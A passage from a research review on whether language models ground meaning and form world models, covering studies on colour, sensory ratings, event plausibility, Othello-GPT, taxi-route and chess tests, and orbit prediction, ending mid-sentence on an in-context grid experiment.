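Ma and Narayanan's conclusion that intelligence requires grounding but not a body depends heavily on their definitions. Someone who considers prediction sufficient for intelligence would reject the need for grounding, and someone who counts physical skill as part of intelligence would say a body is required. Their notion of grounding is also fairly easy to satisfy, since the rules of a game could give symbols consistent values. They take no side on whether text alone can ground meaning. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because building a sufficiently rich digital environment is difficult.

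### What could an experiment settle?

Each position has consequences that researchers could test, although some of these tests go beyond what its supporters have proposed.

| Position | What an experiment could check | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Whether a robot that learned words through perception and action can do things a text-only model can't | Whether the robot understands |
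| Bender and Koller | Whether text-only models fail on physical problems that no text describes | Whether their correct answers mean anything |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Whether a model draws the same inferences from a word as people do | Whether having the same role is enough |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Whether post-training selects states that track facts or raters' opinions | Whether such a function amounts to reference |
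| Floridi and colleagues | Whether models fail wherever human texts are wrong or missing | Whether success elsewhere is more than borrowed |
| Ma and Narayanan | Whether an agent without a body can learn causes and pursue new goals | Whether that counts as intelligence |

A better version of the catapult question would use newly invented parts that no training text mentions. People would then build what the model described and see whether it worked. Researchers can also directly measure how far text can replace perception in such tasks by comparing models with people on colours, sounds and other sensory properties.

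Researchers could test the role of post-training by giving two copies of a pretrained model the same questions, including some on which popular belief is false. Raters would check one copy's answers against measurements and judge the other's by popular belief. The researchers could then look in each copy for a state that affects its answers, and test whether that state tracks the facts or popular belief on new questions. A difference between the copies would show that the raters' standard had shaped what the state tracks. If the state tracked popular belief in both copies, the case that its function is tied to the facts would be much weaker.

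Cojocariu argues that no test conducted in language can distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. This seems right for tests that use only a model's answers. Interventions on activations and tests with robots provide other kinds of evidence, but interpreting that evidence still requires a theory that connects the results to reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree with Floridi and colleagues on every step by which the word "uranium" passed from physicists to books and from books to a model's activations, and still disagree about whether the model's vector refers to uranium.

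## How much of the perceived world can be recovered from text?

Researchers can measure how closely a language model's vectors and answers match what people learn through their senses, even without agreeing on what the model's words refer to. They have compared models with people on how colours look, how strongly a word relates to seeing, tasting or moving, and which events could happen.

### Colour

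Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models with roughly 340 million parameters each. They kept the 18 most common names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples. They assigned each name a position in CIELAB, a colour space with axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. Distances in this space correspond to how different two colours look. They also put each name into 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the models' activations to get a vector for the name.

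They first checked whether colours that look alike have similar vectors. They ranked pairs of colour names by how similar the colours look and again by how similar their vectors are, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means the rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement came from broad clusters. By both measures, "violet" was close to "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", but the order within a cluster did not match consistently.

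A static embedding, fastText, scored 0.23, while BERT averaged 0.19 across all its layers. Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored 0.11 to 0.17. By this measure, the transformers had learned little about colour beyond what word associations contain.

In a second test, a linear map predicted each sample's position in CIELAB. It explained 76% of the variance for BERT, 78% for ELECTRA, 72% for fastText and 70% to 72% for the word counts, after subtracting the score on a control task with shuffled colours. These scores may be high mostly because of how the researchers represented each sample. They averaged the vectors of the names people had given it, weighted by how many people chose each name. If 30 people called a sample "blue" and 21 called it "turquoise", its vector was a mixture in those proportions. The linear map only has to recover the proportions, which come from people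 who saw the sample, and almost any 18 distinct vectors would allow that. The control task doesn't rule out this explanation, because shuffling the colours also breaks the link between the proportions and the colours.

Colour may be hard to learn from language in general. People born blind learn much about what animals look like from what others say, but they learn colour least well, according to the review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

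### Ratings of seeing, tasting and moving

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each sense and with each part of the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, four models from 2022 or 2023 whose sizes are undisclosed. The researchers compared the models' answers with ratings from 829 people in one survey and 3,500 in another.

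The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Six were sensory (vision, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body), and five concerned movement of the feet, hands, mouth, torso and head. The other seven, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, were not directly about the senses. The models were asked to rate 4,442 words on the sensory and movement dimensions and 5,553 on the other seven. PaLM 2 failed to rate many of them, including almost half the words on the sensory dimensions.

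People disagree with each other about such ratings, so the researchers compared how well a model's ratings correlate with one person's to how well two people's ratings correlate with each other. The table shows the difference between the two average correlations in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Zero means that the model agrees with a person as well as another person does, and positive numbers mean that it agrees less well.

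| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Ease of imagining | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Vision | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Hand and arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
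| Foot and leg | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |

The researchers compared each model with a person on each dimension. They found no sign that the model agreed less well than a person in 16 of 28 non-sensory cases, 4 of 24 sensory cases and 2 of 20 movement cases. In all six of those sensory and movement cases, the model was GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues also compared whole patterns of ratings. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles when taste and appearance are included. They treated each word's ratings as a vector, measured the distances between words, and correlated a model's distances with each person's. For the two GPT models, the average correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory dimensions, but 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement. So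 the steady decline they report from non-sensory to sensory to motor knowledge is not equally clear in both families, and the study's title is too strong for GPT-4.

The ratings also measure only what the models can report, which may be less than what they could learn from text. When the researchers asked the models how strongly they experienced a word, the models replied that they had no body, so the final prompt asked how strongly human beings do. A model can answer that question from what people write about taste. If it answers badly, its activations may still contain the information, as probes have shown for other properties.

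### What adding images changes

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned from text alone. To estimate what the images contributed, Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings on each dimension follow their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. If images help, GPT-4 should improve on GPT-3.5, and Gemini on PaLM 2, most on the dimensions closest to vision, and both did. These correlations explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% in Gemini's.

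However, these pairs of models differ in much more than whether they were trained on images. GPT-4 also closed nearly the whole gap on taste, about which pictures reveal little. Gemini, though trained on images, agreed with people less than the text-only GPT-3.5 did on all six senses. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, performed about as well as GPT-4, which they cite as evidence that newer models still struggle with the senses. Because DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, its result also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without.

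Having images doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models, which take both images and text, pictures and sentences that contradicted each other. An ideal observer weights each source by its reliability r, the inverse of its variance:

weight of the image = r(image) / (r(image) + r(text))

If the image is four times as reliable as the text, for example, its weight should be 0.8. The models did shift towards the more reliable source, but only 11% to 82% as steeply as they should have, and many of their answers copied the text. In a related robot experiment, a visual marker identified the correct task in every training frame, but the model never learned to use it because the written instruction was enough to fit the training data. Images that mostly repeat their captions may likewise add little.

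### Possible, impossible and nonsensical events

Knowing the world also means knowing what can happen in it. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this knowledge in language models' activations, using sentences that differ in a single phrase. For example, someone chills a drink with ice (commonplace), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (nonsensical).

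To find the direction that separates two of these categories, the researchers took the activation r at the full stop of each sentence, subtracted one from the other, and averaged over many pairs:

v = average of (r(impossible) − r(commonplace))

Given a new pair of sentences, they classified the one with the larger dot product with v as impossible. They repeated this for every pair of categories and tested the directions on sentences from other studies, some of which were impossible or nonsensical for different reasons. For example, the original impossible events broke laws of physics, but the new ones included a person being born with wings.

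The 11 models included four sizes of GPT-2 from 2019 and newer Llama, OLMo and Gemma models with up to 13 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified sentences at least as well as the probabilities the models gave them. The directions distinguished improbable from impossible events, the hardest to separate, with about 85% accuracy, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* Smaller models could separate nonsense from the rest of the original sentences, but their directions worked less well on new kinds of sentences. The 2-billion threshold is rough. Four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, so the newer models' training data may matter as much as their size.

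The distinctions appeared in the same order across model size, training time and layer depth. Models first separated nonsense from everything else, then the commonplace from the impossible, then the commonplace from the improbable, and finally the improbable from the impossible, which young children also have trouble telling apart.

Lepori and colleagues did not compare their directions with averaged static embeddings, but one set of their sentences provides a similar test. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so their averaged embeddings are identical, yet the directions reliably separated such pairs. The directions also worked on pairs in which the nonsensical sentence contained the word more closely related to the topic, such as research funded by a microscope rather than by a traveller. Sentence probability was systematically wrong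 on these pairs.

People don't always agree on what is possible, and the directions partly captured this too. The researchers measured each sentence along three of them and fitted a regression to predict how many people would call the event possible. They left each sentence out of the fit before predicting it. These are examples from Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model:

| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
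|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

This result shows that the model's activations place five days of wakefulness between five hours and five years, though sentence probability hardly distinguishes them. It doesn't show that the model itself would give these percentages, because the regression learned from people's answers how to weigh the three directions.

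The evidence that models use the directions is much weaker. When the researchers added them to the activations of two small models, the continuations became less likely in the expected order, with the nonsense direction producing the least likely ones. Some examples fit well. For fixing a car, the direction for improbable events produced "rubber band" and the one for nonsense produced "smile". Other examples fit poorly, such as treating a wound using a "Japanese". The researchers compared these edits only with no edit, and a large change in almost any direction might make the output stranger.

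### How a word becomes linked to a scene

All these studies examined finished models. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to watch a link between words and scenes develop. The training text came from transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about the scene, such as "takes book from mother". The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. A model therefore starts with no information connecting "book" in a note to "book" in speech.

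They tested the link with 100 nouns. A model might read a note that a child asked for a new book and then have to complete the child's sentence "I love this". In the control, the note mentioned a toy instead. Surprisal, −log P(word), is low when the model expects a word, so the measure of grounding was

G = surprisal of "book" after the toy note − surprisal of "book" after the book note

averaged over all the nouns, sentences and mismatched notes. If the matching note quadruples the probability of "book", for example, G is log 4, or about 1.4.

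G rose steadily during training in transformers with 4, 12 and 18 layers. Early on, it was larger for nouns whose two tokens often appeared close together in the training text. This relationship then weakened while G kept rising, so how often each pair appeared together doesn't fully explain the result. The models must still have learned to link each noun's two tokens from tokens that occur together, because nothing else connects the two.

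In the 12-layer transformer, the link depended mainly on attention heads around layers 7 and 8. Wu and colleagues call these aggregate heads because they bring information from the scene token to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. Late in training, the average surprisal of the correct word was 4.77. Setting the aggregate heads' outputs to zero raised it to 5.62, while doing the same to an equal number of random heads gave 4.76. Other heads in layers 3 and 4, called gather heads, collect information at the scene token. Removing them did no harm, perhaps because the notes were so simple.

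A one-directional LSTM, an older type of network, failed to learn the link. It reads one token at a time and stores everything it has read in a fixed-size memory. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to this compression and to the LSTM's inability to look up earlier tokens by their content. Compression alone can't be the reason, because Mamba-2, a 2024 design that also has a fixed-size memory, learned the link.

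In this first experiment the "scene" was text, so the model had only learned to match two vocabularies. Wu and colleagues accept that the result could equally count as binding between symbols. They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs, which a separate network trained only on images had turned into vectors. The effect was similar but smaller. Removing the attention heads that carried information from the relevant part of the image raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while removing random heads raised it to 8.11. Wu and colleagues also found heads with the same pattern of attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized vision-language model from 2023, but did not test the effect of removing them.

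### Do image models and text models converge?

A model trained only on images and one trained only on text might arrive at similar representations without any link between them, since photographs and sentences describe the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that this is happening. As the two kinds of model get larger, they increasingly match in which things they represent as similar. The researchers suggest the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

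Their main measure uses images with captions. For each item i, it finds the k images closest to its image in the vision model and the k captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counts the items that appear in both lists:

score(i) = (number of shared neighbours) / k

If three of the ten nearest neighbours are the same, the score is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all items.

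Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that the original test used only 1,024 pairs. In such a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. With millions of images, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle while the language model finds captions about the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both sets are sensible. For one pair of models, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million.

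Some fall is expected, since picking the same ten items out of millions is much harder than from a smaller collection. But agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, held up as the collection grew. Agreement between images and text held up only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, staying at 1% of it. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. They also found that the improvement from stronger language models levels off for recent ones.

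Other measures of similarity support the hypothesis even less. Large networks can get high scores just because of their size, so Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for the similarity expected when there is no real relationship in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). After this correction, agreement on the overall arrangement of items no longer increased with model size, but agreement on which items are neighbours still did. Network design also affects similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to each other (0.864 on a common measure of overall similarity) than trained ones were (0.612).

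The newest evidence in favour comes from *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), which compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a 2025 vision model. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions of the original test and 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. So the trend continues in newer models when the captions describe the images well. Agreement with DINOv3 did not correlate significantly with scores on school mathematics problems, which suggests that it reflects knowledge about the world more than skill in reasoning.

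With good captions, the best pairs of image and text models scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These pairs scored higher than CLIP, even though CLIP was trained on captioned images. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their results don't resolve the objection about fine detail. Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions did not produce detailed agreement.

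These scores all measure how similar representations are, not whether one model could use another's. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this with the J-lens, which gives each word a direction in a model's activations. In language and vision models, these sets of directions matched approximately after a single rotation, which changes where vectors point but not the angles between them. After fitting the rotation on some of the words, the researchers used it to carry a word's vector from a text-only model into a vision-language model, where they added it to one region of an image. The second model reported the corresponding object only in that region.

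This is causal evidence that the two models share a usable structure. However, a vision-language model normally contains a language model and is trained to turn image regions into a form that language model can use. The edit may therefore work because the two language models are alike, rather than because the first one learned the structure of what people see from text alone.

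## Do models recover the system that produced their training sequences?

Researchers train small transformers on sequences from closed worlds, such as board games, and compare what the models learn with the system that produced the sequences. Board games suit this because a computer can generate millions of games, and the rules and the moves so far determine what is on every square. Researchers can therefore fully check a model's representation of the board. They can't do the same for the world that photographs and sentences describe, because nobody can write down its complete state.

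### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc, and the data contained no board, rules or colours. After training on 20 million games, the model almost always predicted legal moves, according to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*.

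Probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed the activations so that the probes read a slightly different position. *Large language models learn to represent the world* describes how the model then predicted moves that were legal in the edited position. This is stronger causal evidence than making one word more likely would be, because changing a single disc can make some moves legal and others illegal.

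These first probes were nonlinear. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes also work if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" for the player about to move, rather than as black or white. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that linear probes are over 99% accurate.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Suppose the model stores m = 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and m = −1 for an opponent's disc. It separately stores t = 1 if it is Black's turn and t = −1 if it is White's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1, but a linear probe can only compute

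am + bt + c

For a black disc, (m, t) is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the two scores average c. The scores for a white disc, where (m, t) is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), also average c, so no choice of a and b can give black discs consistently higher scores than white ones. The "mine or yours" code also suits the game because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) lists similar probing studies of chess, checkers and mazes.

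In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues proposed that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the problem. One such rule might mark a square as a legal move if the square to its right holds an opponent's disc and the next one holds the player's own. This reading is compatible with the results of the probes and edits, because local rules can together produce an accurate representation of the board, and Othello's own rules work line by line. But a collection of rules may work in common positions and fail in rare ones, where a general procedure would still succeed.

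### Same state, same future

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for such gaps using only a model's predictions. They first showed why counting legal moves is a poor test. Their example is a game with seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, in which players can use any column that isn't full. A model that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

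"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two better tests for systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different states, so the model should recognize that at least one continuation is legal after only one of them. That continuation may be many moves long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

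In the distinction test, recall is the share of true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are true. The compression test uses only precision. It is strict because two sequences that lead to the same state have no true differences, so a single difference in the model's predictions reduces that pair's score to zero.

The main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". Vafa and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, or random routes.

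| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection correctly read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, which may partly explain its low distinction scores. A continuation counts as allowed only if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%, and training on shortest routes does little to raise the probability of legal but wasteful turns. Such training can't explain the compression scores, because the best remaining route depends only on the taxi's location and destination.

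The map implied by the random-route model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers over other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't just occasional slips.

Finally, they introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one. The table shows how often the model still produced a valid route to the destination.

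| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips of that length have at least one detour, which is close to the share that failed. A single detour was apparently often enough to make a trip fail, even though it left the taxi at an ordinary intersection from which the model could probably have found the way if the trip had started there.

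The same tests revealed differences between two versions of Othello-GPT that had similar results on legal moves and probes. The version trained on computer-generated games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after detours. The version trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed as soon as detours began.

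### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Random detours may miss a model's worst weaknesses. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) therefore introduces a chess opponent that searches for them. The paper calls a model sound if it never makes an illegal move after any legal sequence. The opponent plays White, and on each turn it chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

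The study tested 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, trained on six collections of games with four training methods, and none was sound. Models trained on the larger collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. But the model trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, compared with 67% of games against an opponent that played random legal moves.

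The corresponding model for 16 million human games did better, with an illegal move in about 39% of games, but those games began with openings from its training data. When each player first made 30 random moves, the rate rose to 86%. Training on random games, which had worked well in Othello, didn't make the chess models sound either.

An opponent that tried to confuse the board probe rather than the model's move prediction was fairly weak at forcing illegal moves. When it did force one from the model trained on 10 million random games, the move was legal on the probe's decoded board only 14% of the time. In the other cases, the model chose a move that was illegal even on that board. Training models to report the board as well as predict moves also made little difference. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has little causal role in most of the models.

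That conclusion fits the last layer, where the probes read the board. By then a model has done nearly all its computation, and what remains mainly serves to predict the next token. A representation of the board in the middle layers could still have guided the move. The attacks don't depend on probes, and they show that the rules the models learned have gaps. Many models also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data, although the rules of chess don't change at that point.

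### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model may also predict its training sequences accurately without learning what a scientist would use to explain them. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer takes the same step.

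They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the model the correct forces for 1% of the observations of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

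They next trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of systems, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They got a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

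The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transformer could hardly infer a planet's mass from its positions, although the force depends on that mass. Each simulated planet had at most a five-hundredth of its sun's mass, and the simulation ignored the pull between planets, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. Two other results avoid this problem. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet, which removes its mass from the answer. In another test, they trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths. The model still gave a wrong law, with a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

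The simulated planets in Vafa and colleagues' experiment all follow ellipses, so Kepler's geometry is enough to predict them. The experiment shows that a model can predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's law, but not that transformers can't learn it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and the later paper found that transformers trained on this format didn't fully develop a good spatial map. It also found that the length of the context controls which kind of world model the transformer learns. A plausible reason is that a model can fit an ellipse to a long stretch of an orbit, but has to estimate the acceleration when it sees only a few recent positions.

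Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on 100 labelled sequences. If the model relies on the board when it learns something new, it should give the same label to all sequences that lead to the same board. Across 100 such datasets, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining on Othello improved neither score.

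The models tended to group boards that allowed the same legal moves. When fine-tuned to write out the whole board, a model often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This is consistent with the successful probes, because a model learning a new task from 100 examples need not rely on the information that probes can read.

### Keeping only what the goal needs

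A model that keeps only enough of the board to find legal moves isn't necessarily wrong. Someone counting the objects in each box can forget which objects they are, but then can't predict what will happen when the key moves to another box. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) uses this idea to distinguish three ways of simplifying a state, with definitions taken from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose actions that earn rewards.

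| What the representation preserves | When it can treat two states as the same |
|---|---|
| How the world works | Every action earns the same reward and leads to equivalent states |
| The value of each action | Every action leads to the same best possible total reward |
| The best action | The best next action is the same |

One test is a planning task in ordinary English. The prompt describes a row of containers, the objects in them and a target arrangement, and the model has to plan how to move along the row and transfer objects. With only examples in the prompt, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, two models from 2023, reached the target in 3% and 2% of cases, respectively. After fine-tuning, they reached it in 88% and 92%.

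Probes read the activation from which each model predicted its next action. Fine-tuning made it much easier for them to recover information that guides the plan, such as the direction of the next object. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100, some of these probes improved by 40 to 70 points. Probes that predicted which container held which object improved by less than 5. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that the models prioritise information needed for the goal over a general model of the world. When they changed the task so that a previously irrelevant detail mattered, fine-tuned models encoded that detail too.

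But the models still encoded the rest of the state elsewhere in the prompt. In fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, the probes recovered the containers with a score of 96 from the activations at the objects' own names. Attention can retrieve that information if a later step needs it. The final activation seems to hold a summary for the next decision.

Li, Cao and Cheung also point out that the legal moves in Othello reveal most of the board, so a model that kept only what it needed to predict legal moves would still encode most of the board. Recovering the board with a probe therefore can't show that next-token training favours complete world models over goal-oriented ones.

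### What transfers to general language models?

One failure also appears in some general models. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave eight language models from 2023 and 2024 puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined who sat where. But when given pairs of incomplete descriptions that left the same arrangements possible, it usually allowed different further statements after each one, so its compression score was only 0.21. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. The strict scoring exaggerates small inconsistencies, but the results show that solving the puzzles didn't require a consistent record of the possible arrangements.

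General models can also learn closed worlds well when developers train them to. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate text-based environments. After each action by an agent, the model had to predict the environment's exact response, such as what the agent finds in a drawer. The paper compared models that had seen three examples with smaller models fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded runs.

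Seven agents also acted inside the fine-tuned simulator, and the same actions were then replayed in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Consistency ratio (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
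| SciWorld (science tasks) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The fine-tuned simulator also worked in ALFWorld rooms with new layouts, so it hadn't simply memorised the old ones. Most of the drift in WebShop came from the simulator having to make up search results. When the simulation started from real results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

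The gap between the first two columns is hard to interpret because fine-tuning teaches a model the environment's wording as well as how the environment works. A response counts as correct only if it matches that wording exactly, even though several wordings can describe the same state in TextWorld. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much Claude had learned about kitchens and drawers before fine-tuning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes between the knowledge a model learns from general text and its ability to predict the results of actions, which further training on records of interaction can improve.

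As with the taxi routes, the simulators did better when their training data included less typical behaviour. A SciWorld simulator trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which takes more misguided actions. The ratio rose to 0.81 when the 4,000 runs came from four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini.

Other results from the small models are harder to apply to language models. The orbit model was trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model has been trained on physics textbooks and can apply Newton's law because people wrote it down. Othello-GPT was trained on sequences generated by a single set of rules, and it had to track the board to predict them well. Web text has no single set of rules behind it. It often states the facts a reader needs, and many continuations are acceptable, so an error about who is holding the key may barely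 increase the training loss. A world described only in a prompt adds another difficulty, because the model can't have stored its particular rules in advance.

Li, Wang and colleagues describe their simulators as maintaining a coherent hidden state, but they measured only outputs. The consistency ratio doesn't establish that such a state exists either, because it compares average success rates and can be high even if individual simulated runs go wrong. A compression test would be more direct. If two different series of actions leave the same objects in the same places, a simulator that tracks the state should respond to any further action in the same way after either series.

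## When reasoning fails, is the representation at fault?

If a language model wrongly names Beth as Carol's grandmother, it may never have encoded the information it needed. It may also have encoded the information but not used it, or used it but run out of layers before reaching the answer. Each cause should leave different evidence and need a different fix.

| Cause | What researchers should find | What should help |
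|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | No probe can read the information | Better training data, or stating the information in the prompt |
| Encoded but not used | A probe can read it, but removing it hardly changes the answer | Prompts or training that lead the model to use it |
| Out of steps | An intermediate result appears and has effects, but too late | Writing the intermediate result out |

It is hard to prove that a model never encoded something, because a probe can miss information encoded in a form it can't read. The only certain cases are those that can be proved mathematically, such as the loss of word order when word vectors are averaged. For a trained language model, the best-documented case is probably the reversal curse, since GPT-3 had apparently never stored its new facts in the reverse direction. Experiments with hidden maps and two-step questions show the other two causes.

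### A grid inside a list of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) tested whether a model can learn a new map from its prompt alone. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid and took a random walk across it, moving at each step to the word directly above, below, left or right. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, received only the list of words visited and predicted the next one. A prediction counted as valid if it was a neighbour of the last word on the list in the grid.

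For each word, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the most recent 50 tokens. As the list grew, the arrangement of these averages came to match the grid. The same happened when the words formed a ring. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still fairly close, as their usual meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, as in the ring.

To measure the match, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy

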